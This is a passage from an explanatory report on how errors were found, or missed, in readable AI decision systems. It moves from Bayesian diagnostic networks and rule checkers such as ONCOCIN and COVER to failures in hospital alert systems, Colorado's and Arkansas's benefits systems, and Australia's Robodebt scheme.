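The tests also exposed mistakes in the network's numbers. Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never appeared in most of the diseases. While evaluating the program, he saw small numbers of them in unexpected places, and he spent the next year watching for them in his own cases before revising the figures. The team had also changed a zero probability without filling in other tables that depended on it, and found the omission only when a test case went wrong.

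Zeros are particularly dangerous because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. The Stanford University teaching slide *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance* attributes misdiagnoses in 10 percent of cases to incorrect zeros. Likewise, because of the zero in the flu network's table, the model assigns flu a probability of 100 percent if a coughing patient has no allergy.

QMR-DT's builders saved time by converting an existing program, QMR, whose developers had spent more than 20 person-years on its knowledge base. QMR used a scale from 1 to 5 for how often each disease produced each finding. One of its main developers helped translate the five ratings into probabilities, from 0.025 for a 1 to 0.985 for a 5. A reviewer can check the five probabilities in a minute, but a bad translation would affect thousands of arrows in the network.

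In the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) describe a serious error that arose when they estimated how common each disease was from 1984 hospital discharge statistics. The statistics listed 3,000 patients with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and 3,000 women with it, so by subtraction the probability of the disease in men became zero. The team discovered the mistake when they ran a case and the correct diagnosis came out as impossible, though a doctor who read the entry for the disease would probably have spotted it.

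On 23 new cases, each with a single disease, QMR-DT ranked the correct diagnosis first in 12 and among the top five in 18, compared with 11 and 21 for QMR. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test this small could have detected only a large difference. The cases also came from medical teaching material, and the team did not use QMR in the interactive way its developers intended. The results give no clear evidence that making the assumptions explicit made the diagnoses much worse.

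MUNIN, a network of about a thousand variables, diagnoses nerve and muscle disorders from electrical recordings of muscles. Its builders drew its probabilities from physiological models and specialists' judgement. In *Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the expert EMG assistant MUNIN*, Rosenfalck, Andersen and colleagues (1996) tested it on 30 cases from seven specialists. The specialists discussed 11 of the cases and tried to agree on a diagnosis for each. For the other 19, the standard was the diagnosis of the specialist who had supplied the case. The specialists judged that MUNIN performed as well as an experienced neurophysiologist, and noted that it coped well with conflicting findings and multiple diseases. The study assessed MUNIN's diagnoses, so it provides little evidence about whether a specialist could find a fault by reading the network.

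### Finding the numbers that matter

Nobody can check thousands of probabilities with equal care. Sensitivity analysis helps identify which ones most need checking by changing a probability and measuring how much the answer changes. The table shows this analysis for the flu network.

| Change to the table for cough | Probability of flu, given a cough | Probability of flu, given a cough and no allergy |
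|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% |
| Both flu and allergy: 0.90 becomes 0.95 | 48% | 100% |
| Neither flu nor allergy: 0 becomes 0.05 | 39% | 64% |

The two changes are the same size, but only the second matters much, so an auditor with a spare hour should use it to check coughs that neither flu nor an allergy explains.

Middleton and colleagues found something similar in QMR-DT. When they replaced their estimates of how common each disease was with one figure for all diseases, the program still ranked 18 of the 23 correct diagnoses in its top five. The network also has leak probabilities, which allow for findings that no disease in the network has caused. When the researchers then set all of these to 1 in 100,000, only 14 correct diagnoses stayed in the top five. Leak probabilities are easy to overlook because they represent causes that the builders left out.

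A Bayesian network can perform well even if its probabilities are rough. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* notes that experts' first answers are often wrong, but that ballpark probabilities may work as well as carefully refined ones. In experiments published in 1996, Malcolm Pradhan and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities in networks for liver and bile disease. Even large amounts of noise reduced diagnostic performance only modestly.

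This is reassuring for builders, who can't expect an expert to distinguish 0.70 from 0.75. It is less helpful to auditors, because a network can perform well while many of its individual numbers are wrong. Random errors tend to cancel across many findings, but a duplicated test pushes every affected patient's diagnosis in the same direction, and a probability wrongly set to zero rules out a disease completely. Robustness to noise offers little protection against either error.

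Other methods check whether one patient's findings fit together. In the early 1990s, Finn Jensen and colleagues proposed a measure of conflict that compares the network's probability for the whole set of findings with what that probability would be if the findings were unrelated. Findings that belong to the same illness should occur together more often than unrelated ones would.

A patient might have confirmed flu but no cough. If flu and coughing were unrelated, about 8.3 percent of patients would have this combination. The network gives it a probability of only 1.8 percent, so the findings conflict. The patient may be unusual, somebody may have recorded a result wrongly, or the network may lack an important variable. The measure can prompt a doctor to look again, but it can't identify the correct explanation. It would also miss the duplicated test, because two positive results for the same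 disease appear to agree.

### Approximate answers and misleading arrows

Reproducing an answer can be difficult too. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every network. Many networks are easy to calculate exactly, especially those with few arrows. QMR-DT was not easy to calculate exactly, so its builders estimated the probabilities by random simulation. A case took an average of 94 minutes on a Macintosh, whereas QMR took 5 to 20 seconds on a different machine.

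A random simulation may give a different answer each time it runs, even on a much faster modern computer. Middleton and colleagues ran each case twice and compared the probabilities of the ten leading diseases. The correlation between runs was 0.93 overall but only 0.61 for one patient with a heart attack. An auditor who reran that case would have to work out whether a surprising answer came from the medical knowledge or from the simulation.

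Arrows can mislead readers in a different way. In a network with only flu and cough, a builder could draw the arrow in either direction. An arrow from flu to cough needs the probability of flu and the probability of a cough given flu. An arrow from cough to flu needs the probability of a cough and the probability of flu given a cough. With suitable numbers, both networks describe exactly the same patients, so patient records alone can't show which arrow represents a cause.

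Adding allergy to the network can show which way the arrow between cough and flu points. If arrows ran from allergy to cough and from cough to flu, then once the doctor knew about the cough, learning of an allergy would not change the probability of flu. In the original network, it lowers that probability from 48 to 17 percent. Records could therefore distinguish these two graphs, although many larger networks also contain arrows that could point either way.

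Even experts sometimes draw arrows that make no causal sense. QMR-DT has an arrow from heart attack to a history of smoking, because its builders treated every finding as an effect of disease. Shwe and colleagues knew this was wrong and accepted it as a temporary simplification. With the arrow this way, a history of smoking still raises the probability of a heart attack, but the network gets some combinations of findings wrong. For example, it misses that when a patient has had a heart attack, a history of diabetes should make smoking less necessary as an explanation.

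An arrow that a program learns from data needs at least as much caution. If hospital records include stained fingers and lung cancer but not smoking, which causes both, the program may connect the two directly. The connection could help predict cancer, but washing the patient's hands would not prevent it. A reader who knows about smoking can recognise that it is missing, but anyone who takes the arrow as a cause will draw the wrong conclusion, even though the model predicts well.

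Recent software can also get a network's structure from a language model. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses one to propose the relevant factors and estimate their probabilities, then applies Bayesian calculation to them. The paper says the method provides a "traceable audit trail", but warns that the language model's biases or invented structure may carry over into the network. A reviewer could follow every step of the calculation and still need a subject expert to judge whether the network's arrows are correct.

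## Did checking written rules find errors before the system was used?

Checking written rules found errors before systems were used, and also found some in finished systems that their builders had already tested. Automated static checks found most of these errors, and people who read the rules without such help did much worse. But a static check compares rules with each other, so it misses a wrong rule that is consistent with the rest.

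### Checking one chemotherapy dose

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. Each programme had a written protocol that set out which drugs to give and when to lower the doses. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the team was still writing them.

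Their example concerns the dose of Cytoxan, a cancer drug, within a drug combination called CVP. Someone had added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had introduced errors. The checker works as follows:

1. It collects all the rules that set this dose. Rules for other drugs go into separate groups.
2. It lists the conditions that these rules use. There are three: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation treatment.
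3. It makes a table of every combination of answers. Three yes-or-no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.
4. It finds the rules that apply to each combination and compares the doses they give.

| Combination | Blood counts good enough? | First cycle? | First since radiation? | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80, 76 | No fault |
| C2 | No | Yes | Yes | 667, 67 | Redundant |
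| C3 | Yes | Yes | No | 76 | No fault |
| C4 | No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| C5 | Yes | No | Yes | 76 | No fault |
| C6 | No | No | Yes | 600, 69 | Conflict |
| C7 | Yes | No | No | 76 | No fault |
| C8 | No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rules 600 and 69 give different doses to the same patients. ONCOCIN stopped as soon as one rule had supplied a dose, so the dose would depend on which rule it tried first. Rules 80 and 76 also give different doses for C1, but they don't conflict, because Rule 76 is a default that ONCOCIN used only when the ordinary rules had failed.

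Rules 667 and 67 give the same dose, which is harmless until someone revises one but not the other. In a system with certainty factors, such as MYCIN, the duplicate would do harm immediately because the system would count the same evidence twice.

For C4 and C8, the checker writes out the conditions of a possible new rule and leaves the dose blank for the expert to fill in. Sometimes no new rule is needed because the combination can't occur, such as a pregnant man in a table about pregnancy. According to Suwa and colleagues, only conflicts are always real errors, so an expert has to review the other findings.

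Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table. A fourth condition would give 16 rows, and 20 conditions would give more than a million. The checker kept its tables small by handling each group of rules separately, and it split any table that was still too big to display.

If someone mistyped the dose in Rule 80 as 520 milligrams per square metre of body surface instead of 250, the checker would report nothing, because combination C1 would still have one ordinary rule and one definite dose. An expert who filled the gap at C4 with the wrong dose would even make the table look better. To catch either mistake, someone would have to compare the rule with the protocol or run a case whose correct dose they already knew.

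Suwa and colleagues report that the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. The specialists found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. The paper gives no error counts, but it shows that checking could begin before ONCOCIN was able to run any patient cases.

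The method suited ONCOCIN because it treated every condition as definitely true or false, so a patient could match only one row. With MYCIN's certainty factors, a patient could partly match several rows. Most later checkers had the same limitation, so MYCIN, the best-known expert system, was a poor candidate for this kind of check.

### From pairs of rules to whole chains

Later programs looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed. Besides conflicting and redundant rules, CHECK searched for rules that led back to themselves, conditions that nothing could satisfy and conclusions that the system could never reach.

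Such searches can catch simple mistakes. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, give the example of a rule that concludes that someone is a "PROFESOR", a misspelling that a human reader could easily miss. The checker flags it because no other rule uses that spelling, so no other rule can use the conclusion.

The same group, at Concordia University in Montreal, built COVER, which could follow whole chains of rules. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal describe running it on five systems that other organisations or colleagues had built. One was DISPLAN, which the UK health service used to plan patients' care. DISPLAN had a rule that a homeless patient is not going home. Another rule marked every category of the home assessment as irrelevant for homeless patients, and "going home" was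 one of those categories. The system could therefore conclude both "no" and "irrelevant" for a question that allowed only one answer. Each rule looks sensible on its own, and a reader would notice the conflict only by remembering that "going home" was one of the categories.

The builders had tested all five systems to their own satisfaction and delivered them, and three were in everyday use. The faults COVER found are therefore good evidence that static checks can catch what ordinary testing misses, but weaker evidence that checking protected users, because the faulty rules had already reached them. The builders later corrected the faults, but the study did not measure how often they had affected the systems' advice.

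Many of COVER's reports were false alarms. For example, it reported that DMS1, a system Bell Canada used to diagnose equipment faults, lacked a rule for cases where a technician had replaced a fuse that hadn't blown. The rule was unnecessary because technicians leave sound fuses in place. Preece and Shinghal found the simplest checks, such as looking for conditions that nothing could satisfy, most worthwhile because they ran quickly and usually pointed to real errors. Tracing every chain was much slower and took hours on DMS1, the largest system.

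Preece's later review, *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, concludes that COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in every system the review lists from this study. The review's table shows 40 conflicts among DISPLAN's 405 rules and other objects. But Preece and Shinghal's original table appears to put that figure under circular chains, so the review may have swapped the counts for conflicts and circular chains. This matters because designers sometimes create circular chains on purpose, whereas a conflict is nearly always a mistake.

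### Planting faults and counting how many people find

Finding faults in a real system doesn't show how many remain. Researchers can get around this by planting known faults and counting how many each method detects. Three of the five evaluations of checking methods in Preece's review did this.

Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai, at the University of Minnesota, planted plausible faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. The faults imitated mistakes in specifying what the system should do, in designing it, or in writing its rules. They compared a static check with function-based testing, which used cases chosen according to what the system was supposed to do, and structure-based testing, which used cases chosen to exercise each part of the system.

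| Type of planted fault | Found by static check | Found by structure-based testing | Found by function-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 38% | 54% | 75% |
| Design | 27% | 68% | 92% |
| Implementation | 19% | 74% | 62% |

The static check found the fewest faults of every type, but the comparison put it at a greater disadvantage than most real projects would. The tool could only compare rules in pairs, and the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which Preece notes is rarely possible in industry. The study also didn't report which faults each method caught, so the static check may have found some that testing missed.

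A study at the University of Savoie in France addressed that gap. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet took a real 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults, which was too large to test exhaustively, and made three versions with different planted faults. They then ran three tools on each version:

- SACCO, which looked for conflicts and redundancies, found at least 35 percent of the faults.
- COCTO, which looked for missing knowledge, found at least 27 percent.
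- SYCOJET, which used the rules to generate test cases, also led to at least 27 percent, although its cases exercised no more than 46 percent of the rules.

Together the tools found at least 61 percent of the faults in each version. Less than 29 percent of the faults they detected were found by more than one tool, so leaving out any tool would probably have left more faults undetected. SYCOJET also shows that inspectable structure lets a program work out from the rules which cases are worth testing, even when the rules alone aren't enough to determine whether an answer is right.

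### Readers with and without tools

The most direct test of human readers came from the nuclear industry. *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* reports an experiment that Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, at the contractor SAIC, ran for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute. Twenty participants spent three days looking for faults in two real expert systems. One tracked emergency operating procedures at a boiling water reactor, and the other assessed the safety of a pressurised water reactor. The participants came from nuclear utilities, the Commission's training centre and other organisations, and the groups had similar experience of nuclear engineering and software.

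Ten people worked on each system. Half used the best available manual methods, which included tracing written requirements to particular rules and inspecting the rules directly. The other half used the same kinds of method but also received the results of automated checks. Some of those results came from VERITE, an improved version of COVER, and others came from MetaCheck, an imaginary tool whose output the researchers simulated.

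Preece reports that groups given tool results found almost twice as many faults as groups without them, took 18 percent less time and raised half as many false alarms. Groups with results from VERITE found 59 percent of the planted faults, and groups with results from MetaCheck found 69 percent. These figures imply that unaided groups found only about a third, even though they had training and relevant experience and had been told specifically to look for faults.

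This result counts against the idea that people can make a system safe by reading it. Preece calls inspection arguably the least reliable checking method, although a survey of business developers found it was the most common. But the experiment had only about five people in each group, and it did not include running test cases.

MetaCheck had an advantage because its simulated results drew on extra engineering information about the two systems, so it could look for faults that were not visible in the rules alone. A real tool would need someone to supply that information in a form it could use. Even with this help, the groups missed nearly a third of the faults.

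### A jet backpack for astronauts

Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, examined a single program in depth, a prototype expert system for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit. This was a backpack with gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside a spacecraft. It had two control units, A and B, and if one failed, the pilot had to work out which and switch to a backup mode. The prototype was meant to do this automatically, using 104 rules written in a language called CLIPS. It was a demonstration that its developers had not tested exhaustively, so its faults are not evidence about equipment that astronauts used.

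Static checks and close reading found several mistakes. Four rules required the automatic attitude hold, which keeps the astronaut from rotating, to be off when it should have been on. One rule recorded the fact "checking thruster", while other rules used "checking thrusters". Two other rules had the same name, and four facts the program could record had no effect.

Testing revealed different and generally more serious problems. Rushby and Crow divided the possible inputs into eleven classes, grouping inputs that the program should handle in the same way, and ran thousands of cases. The program failed in four of the classes. When the pilot gave no command, it went into an endless loop. When it received several commands at once, it reported that both control units were working without testing either. In the other two classes, it reported a joint failure of the units before it finished checking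 them.

The failure with several commands occurred because the program had rules for recognising wrong thruster settings but none for recognising right ones. It assumed a control unit was sound if no rule fired, so it would treat a broken unit as healthy if nobody had written a rule for the situation. The rule trace would not reveal this mistake, because it would look the same whether the unit had passed a test or had never been tested.

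Preece's review shows that COVER later found no missing rules in this program. A checker looks for gaps only among the inputs declared possible, and the developers had assumed that commands would arrive one at a time. This may explain why COVER missed this gap.

A problem with the order of the rules was even harder to see. Rushby and Crow studied the rules exhaustively and still could not explain why the program usually worked. When the program flagged unit A as suspect, two sets of rules became eligible at once. One set tested unit A in its backup mode, and the other, the recovery rules, marked it good. The tests ran first only because they came earlier in the file, and the CLIPS documentation warned that programmers could not rely on this order. When Rushby and Crow moved the recovery rules ahead of the tests, without changing the text of any rule, the program flagged unit A as suspect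 and then marked it good without testing it.

Promoters of rule-based languages often claimed that people could understand the rules without thinking about how the computer runs them. Rushby and Crow called this "a dangerous delusion". They recommended that CLIPS offer a testing mode that puts tied rules in random order, so that a program relying on accidental order would fail visibly before anyone depended on it.

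The choice of task was partly to blame. The backpack program followed a fixed sequence of steps, which is awkward to express as rules. Rushby and Crow reproduced most of it in about 100 lines of BASIC, an ordinary programming language, while the corresponding rules took up 1,467 lines. Fewer rules would have been easier to inspect, and a conventional program would probably have been more readable for this task.

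### Comparing a program with the law

None of these checks could show that the rules matched an outside authority. That comparison is easier for legislation, because the correct rules are published. In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for translating statutes into code. Programmers and lawyers work through the law together and write the code for each passage next to its text, so readers can compare the two.

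The researchers found a bug in the official implementation of the French family benefits rules by going back to the statute and building a separate version from it. A static check of the official program might well have missed the bug, because a program can depart from the law without contradicting itself.

ONCOCIN's builders could have made a similar comparison, since the protocols specified the doses. MYCIN's builders had no such text to check most of their rules against, so nobody could look up whether the 0.6 in RULE036 was correct.

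### How much the evaluations can support

The evidence is thin. Preece concluded that knowledge about the effectiveness of checking methods was "very limited", and that combining the five evaluations was almost impossible. Each evaluation used a different static checker, and the systems ranged from a 41-rule exercise to working products with hundreds of rules. The Savoie study used three altered versions of one program, too few to estimate reliably how many faults the tools would find in other systems.

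The five evaluations were also not fully independent of one another. Preece helped build COVER and took part in two of the studies, and the nuclear experiment used a tool derived from COVER. Rushby and Crow's backpack program was also among the systems that COVER checked. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* reports another trial on the same program, using a set of Lockheed tools called EVA.

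Another problem with planted faults is that a method's score depends on which ones the researchers choose. A study with many spelling errors would favour static checks, while one with many wrong doses would favour test cases. To plant a realistic mixture, researchers would need records of the errors developers actually make. Preece found these records hard to obtain, partly because developers did not want to publicise their failures.

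## Which errors survived in rules that could be read?

Serious errors survived for months or years even though people could read the rules. Some were in data or software that the rules depended on. Others were visible in the rules themselves, but nobody looked, or the people who noticed could not get them corrected.

Some of the best-documented cases come from hospitals and benefits agencies. Both apply many written rules to people, and researchers, lawyers and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the failures.

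### Four faulty alerts at one hospital

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. Many alerts come from if-then rules like MYCIN's but without certainty factors. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had developed its own electronic record system. With the source code, the logs and access to the developers, they could reconstruct each failure in unusual detail.

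| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | About 3 years and 3 months | 9,774 missed alerts | It failed during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 missed alerts | Researchers saw a gap in a graph |
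| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade had a side effect | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

The researchers estimated these effects by comparing the number of alerts with the trend in normal periods. The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so there were fewer patients than alerts.

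Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats and often disturbs the thyroid gland. A rule in one hospital's record system triggered an alert suggesting a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year without a test in the past year. In November 2009, the system's code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code, and new patients would not have triggered the alert for a year anyway. The number of alerts therefore fell so gradually that nobody noticed. In February 2013, a researcher was demonstrating the system when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

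A physician reading this rule would have found no medical error in it. A reader could find the fault only by comparing the code in the rule with the hospital's current list of drugs. An automatic check that covered both could have caught the mismatch.

The fault in the lead-test rule was much easier to see. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match. The system treated both conditions as false, so the alert could never appear. Anyone who opened the rule could have noticed that a smoking condition was out of place in a reminder about two-year-olds. A static check for conditions that can never be true might also have caught the error.

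An alert for children of one age stopped in 2009, while similar alerts for other ages continued. It resumed in 2011, after someone removed extra conditions from its rule without recording the change. That person may have read the rule and seen the problem, but researchers learned of the failure only later, when they graphed the activity of all 201 alerts in the system.

By then the rule looked normal. The log where engineers were supposed to record their edits had no entry for it since 2006. An automatic log showed that someone had changed the rule, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of edits. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to recover the earlier version. An auditor who wants to explain a past decision needs the rules that were in force that day and can't get them by reading today's rules.

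In the other two cases, the rules themselves were correct. Before the upgrade, which the hospital had considered low-risk, a programmer had tidied the code that processed reminders, adding a command meant to stop variables in one routine from interfering with those in another. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests.

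The antiplatelet rule recommended aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on a separate service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After a server restarted, the service identified none, so doctors received the recommendation even for patients already taking aspirin. Users complained almost at once, but the teams needed several weeks to find and fix the cause. Reading the rule would not have helped them much, since it was working as written.

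The two failures that produced unwanted alerts ended within days or weeks, while the two that suppressed alerts lasted for years. A convincing explanation is that a doctor can hardly miss a recommendation to give an infant a mammogram, but has little reason to notice a missing reminder. Still, four cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Other hospitals, and alerts that doctors dismiss

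Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who are usually physicians responsible for their hospitals' information technology, through an email list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen had seen an upgrade contribute to a malfunction, and 18 had seen a change in codes or data fields do so. The sample was not representative, and people who had dealt with malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the answers make it unlikely that the Boston hospital was unusual.

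Of the 29 officers, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, and 14 had noticed them while using the system themselves. Only nine had found any through ongoing testing, and six through reports on the alerts' performance. The published answers have no category for reading the rules, so they don't measure how often that worked. None of the officers was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and only two were very confident.

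Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later developed a classification of failures and found the same patterns across organisations and record systems. These included changed codes, faulty upgrades, mistakes in moving rules between computer environments, and the difficulty of designing an alert correctly.

Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine failures that involved the way a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or by injection. A common cause was a short list of codes that included routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body, so an eye drop could set off a warning meant for tablets.

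When clinicians often dismiss, or override, an alert, its rule may be broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) links overrides to malfunctions, which can follow changes in medical recommendations, hospital policy or software. But overrides are hard to interpret. A doctor whose patient was already taking aspirin was right to dismiss the antiplatelet alert, but doctors also dismiss alerts from rules that work as intended, because the warning doesn't matter for that patient or because they have stopped paying attention. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, regard this fatigue as unavoidable when a system produces many irrelevant alerts for every useful one.

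An override rate therefore means little until someone has judged whether the alerts were appropriate. Park and colleagues used patients' records to assess both the alerts and the physicians' responses. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) also examined whether alerts and overrides were appropriate, using more than two years of reports from a Saudi academic medical centre. Both methods review only alerts that appeared, so neither can detect a failure like the amiodarone one, where the alert was missing.

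### Wrongly translated rules in Colorado

Hospital alerts are mostly advice, whereas a wrong rule in a benefits system can cut off someone's food or medical care. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the Colorado Benefits Management System between September 2004 and April 2007. The system determined eligibility for Medicaid, which is public health insurance for people on low incomes, and for food stamps and other benefits. Some of the wrong rules were:

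- The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that did not exist in law.
- It denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility".
- It stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law.
- It gave food stamps to college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

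A reader ought to be able to find these errors, because the state had the rules in decision tables and the law set out the correct version. Citron could identify the errors from the state's release notes, which described each correction to the tables, and could cite the legal provision that each rule had broken. An outsider could hardly do the same for an opaque learned model.

The 900 rules may not all have been wrong. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes them as rules that had never gone through the public consultation required for new regulations, and a rule could skip that step and still be correct. But state auditors also found evidence of a serious problem, with at least one error in 72 percent of sampled food stamp applications and 41 percent of sampled Medicaid cases, though not all of these errors necessarily came from the rules.

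Few people seem to have compared the tables with the law before the system was used. Colorado introduced it statewide after a 20-day pilot in a few counties, and Citron reports that the contractor, EDS, did not test it for mistakes in the policy it contained. The system also lacked a usable rule trace, so a person who lost benefits could not look up which rule had caused the decision, even though the rule was written down.

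Errors could remain long after people had found them. The *Denver Post* reported on the cancer rule in May 2005, but the state did not correct it until March 2007. Meanwhile, county workers who knew that the system would give a wrong answer entered fictitious data to get the right one. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. The workarounds helped applicants but made the records less reliable for later audits of the decisions.

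Colorado was an extreme case, but not the only one. In Texas, a 2007 audit of a similar system found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases. Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 because of mistakes in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

The state still uses the system. *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), a paper from the anti-poverty group Colorado Center on Law and Policy, puts the cost of maintenance and updates at $30 million to $50 million a year since 2018. Readable rules still need people to keep them current, as Digital Equipment Corporation had found with XCON, its expert system for configuring computers.

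### Seventeen pages of code in Arkansas

In January 2016, Arkansas changed how it allocated home care to elderly and disabled people on Medicaid. Nurses had previously visited people at home and used their own judgement to set the weekly hours. Under the new system, a nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) sorted each person into one of 23 groups with a fixed number of hours.

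The algorithm was readable, at least to a programmer. Its author, Brant Fries, testified that it took up 17 pages in a "very basic language that any programmer can understand". But *ARChoices*, a handout from the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who sued the state, reports that the head of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and didn't know of anyone at the agency who could.

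A software vendor had translated the 17 pages into the program that the state used. At a federal trial in October 2016, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid asked Fries to work through the case of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand. His answer differed from the program's, and the state's lawyer admitted a mistake. The Markup (2020) reports that lawyers also discovered during litigation that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. This error reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

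The vendor's program determined how much care people received, so strictly speaking the 17 pages were not inspectable structure. An official could have studied every page without finding the error. But Fries could check the program against the pages. Without them, Jacobs could still have shown that her hours were too few for her needs, but it would have been much harder to show that the state had miscalculated them.

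Other problems were in the algorithm itself, so a perfect translation would have preserved them. The system recorded that a man whose foot had been amputated had "no foot problems", and his hours then fell. Someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia received the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone. De Liban found such problems by comparing the code and the assessment manual with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked for help. De Liban was arguing for one side, and people can reasonably disagree about how many hours a condition requires. But the agency could not easily defend its figures, because it admitted losing the data behind each group's hours. As with many of MYCIN's rules, the allocations were recorded without the reasons for them.

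The agency's own review in May 2016 found that the new system had reduced care for about 4,000 people, or 47 percent of those in the programme. Some of those reductions may have been what the state intended, so the figure isn't an error rate. In a separate state lawsuit, the plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of the state Supreme Court's decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

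The courts ruled against the state mainly because it had not properly notified people of the change in how it set hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016) reported that the judge in the federal case found the notice inadequate. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that in May 2018 a state judge barred it from using the algorithm until it adopted the rule properly, because its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. In September 2018, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a legislative committee had cleared new rules that would let the algorithm return, despite testimony from disabled people that it had left them with too little care.

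### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department compared people's reported earnings with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records often showed only a total for a longer period. If recipients did not supply old pay records, the system could assume that they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

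The problem is easy to see with an example. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and nothing for the other half. The annual total is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, and dividing it by 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300. (These are invented figures, not the actual benefit rates.)

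| Amount per fortnight | Working half of the year | Jobless half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$150 | A$150 |

The person claims benefits only while out of work and correctly receives 13 × A$500 = A$6,500. Using averaged earnings, the system calculates that only 13 × A$150 = A$1,950 was due. It therefore finds a debt of A$4,550, although the person owes nothing.

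Averaging would give the right answer for someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It goes wrong when earnings vary, and many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or fallen. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford wrote in an article for Austaxpolicy. He had prepared a report on averaging for the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

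The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In the report's preface, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication, reported that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

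Unlike Colorado's wrong rules, Robodebt's rule did what its designers intended, so a programmer who checked the code against the department's specification would have found that they matched. The fault became visible only when someone compared the specification with the law or worked through the case of a person with uneven earnings.

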